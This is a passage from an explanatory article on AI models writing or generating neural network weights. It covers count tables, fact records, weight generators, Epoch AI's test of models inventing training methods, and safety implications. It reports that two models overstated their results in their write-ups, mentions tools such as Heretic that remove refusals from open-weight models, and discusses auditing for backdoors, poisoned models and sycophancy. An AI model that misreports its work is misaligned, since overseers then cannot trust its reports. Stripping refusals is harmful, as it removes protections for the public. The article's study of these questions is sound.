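Kim equates this with making the network about 1.5 times as large. The estimate comes from a published scaling law in which the loss (the natural logarithm of the perplexity) is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of weights. The logarithms of the two scores are 3.95 and 3.84, a ratio of 1.03, and 1.03 raised to the power 1/0.076 is about 1.5. Average accuracy on ten tests rose by only 1.2 points. The largest gains came on tests where common associations help, as one would expect from tables of counts.

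The comparison favors the tables. They take up more than 30 times as much storage as the trained network, and their counts come from 31.8 billion tokens that the model without tables never saw. Both networks trained on 10 billion tokens, so a fairer baseline would have trained on all 41.8 billion, and it might have closed the gap. The experiment shows that written tables can help a small network, but it doesn't show that counting is a better use of text than training.

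Kim's system for adding new facts is further from training. Putting the facts into the tables didn't work, because the last few tokens before an answer are usually part of a standard question. If every question ends with "was born in", a table based on those words can't give different birthplaces for different people. Kim therefore stores each fact as a separate record with three parts: the subject's name, the network's internal state at the point where the answer belongs, and the answer. When the name has appeared in the last 64 tokens and the current state closely matches the stored one, the system raises the answer's score above all others.

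After storing 10,000 facts, the system answered 99.9% of the questions and 97.4% of their paraphrases correctly, and it left 98.2% of unrelated answers unchanged. Adding a fact took 12 milliseconds. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model recalled at most 36.3% of the facts and its perplexity rose above 1,000, so it was practically ruined. But only the exact name triggers a record, so a question about "the physicist who discovered radium" would not trigger one stored under "Marie Curie". The records are a small database attached to a network, and they work well for the kind of information people keep in databases.

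### Networks that learn to write weights

Other researchers train a network to produce the weights of new networks. The first network learns from examples, so nobody has to state a procedure for setting the weights. *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that the millions of existing trained networks are a kind of data, like images or text, and that weight generators should learn from them. The argument depends on good networks lying in small, highly structured regions of the space of possible weights. According to the paper, generated weights often perform as well as fine-tuned ones, and adapting a model this way takes orders of magnitude fewer resources.

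Gupta and Biggs (2026), in *DeepWeightFlow*, describe a generator that produces complete sets of weights for several kinds of network, including image classifiers and the text model BERT. It uses flow matching, a relative of the diffusion models in experiment 2. Training starts from a list of random numbers z and the weights w of a real trained network, and mixes them:

x = (1 − t)z + tw

The value t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real network). The generator takes x and t as input and is trained to predict w − z, the direction from the noise to the network. To make a new network, it starts from fresh noise and moves in small steps in the direction it predicts.

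Weights are awkward data for this because the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. A layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, so two networks that behave identically can look very different as lists of numbers. To deal with this, the method first rearranges the units of the example networks so that they correspond, which is the "re-basining" in its full name.

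Language models can also generate weights. NeuroGen (2025) trains one to do so, whereas Astra had no special training for the MIT tasks. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) trains a compiler that turns a plain-language description into a small neural program. These programs are meant for jobs such as picking out the important lines in a log file or ranking search results by what the user meant. Direct writing looks least promising for such jobs, since nobody can say exactly what makes a log line important.

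Gradient descent is still needed to train the generator, and for methods like DeepWeightFlow it also produced the example networks. The generator saves compute overall if it produces enough new networks to offset the compute used to train it. It is also likely to be least reliable on networks unlike any it learned from, and a language model that can reason from a game's source code has an advantage there.

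### Patching a network and inventing a training method

Goedecke says language models will mostly help by improving training, and the research group Epoch AI has tested a demanding version of that task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking models to come up with a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The paper's technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

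The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models, which already knew the method, did better but did not fully solve the task. Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Their agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results.

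Inventing a training method is much harder than repairing Qwen. For the repair, Astra had hints in its prompt about what might be wrong, could test an edit on a batch of practice problems, and needed the edit to work in only one model. The only way to judge a training method is to train models with and without it. Suppose the method adds one point to a test score, and scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of one point. Detecting the gain with 80% probability would then take about 16 runs with the method and 16 without it. The method should also work on models and data that its inventor never tried.

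A good training method is also more useful than Astra's edit because it can improve every model that comes after it. The edit works only in Qwen3.5-0.8B, since the looping direction is a list of 1,024 numbers whose meaning depends on that model's other weights. Even the next version of Qwen would need a new search.

Epoch AI's result is therefore weak evidence about weight writing, which needs different skills. It bears more directly on Goedecke's alternative, because it shows that models were not yet good at inventing training methods. But they can improve training in less ambitious ways. Owen and Bye note that AI can already do software engineering for AI research, create datasets, and optimise a predefined measure. Those abilities help with almost any model and don't require giving up gradient descent.

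### Faster progress and better inspection

Pause AI wants frontier AI development to stop until developers can prove it is safe and it is under democratic control. Franzen reports that the group's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, responded to the MIT post by warning that successful weight editing could speed up dangerous progress. Franzen writes that this could happen, for example, if capable models modify other models and eventually themselves.

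The experiments provide little evidence of such a speed-up so far. Franzen notes that the researchers did not show any savings in time or computing over ordinary training. The attempt to improve Gemma failed, and Qwen's gain came from removing an obstacle. To improve itself repeatedly, a model would need to add abilities or keep finding new obstacles to remove. Misuse is a more immediate concern. People already use tools such as Heretic to stop open-weight models from refusing requests, and a language model that can work out such edits on its own would make this easier.

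The same skill might make models safer. Takehi wrote on X that models may treat weights "like readable, editable code", finding failures and patching them directly. Franzen describes a possible AI debugger that would take a developer's description of a failure, look for the cause and propose a repair. But Franzen also points out that individual weights don't necessarily have clear meanings the way named functions in a program do.

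The case for using Astra to correct known faults is stronger than the case for using it to find hidden ones. The car visibly stalled and Qwen visibly looped, so anyone could check whether the repairs had worked. An auditor looking for a backdoor may have no such symptom to start from, and if they find nothing, the model could be safe or they could have missed something. Astra failed to pick out the sycophantic model from its weights, which is discouraging because it knew which trait to look for and had another version of the model to compare.

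This makes the risks and benefits uneven. Someone who wants a higher score can keep any edit that raises it without understanding why it works, whereas an auditor has to understand enough to be confident that nothing is missing. Developers could measure progress on auditing by hiding known faults in many models and counting an auditor's misses and false alarms. Goworek and colleagues' tests with poisoned models and malicious adapters are a small start on such measurement.
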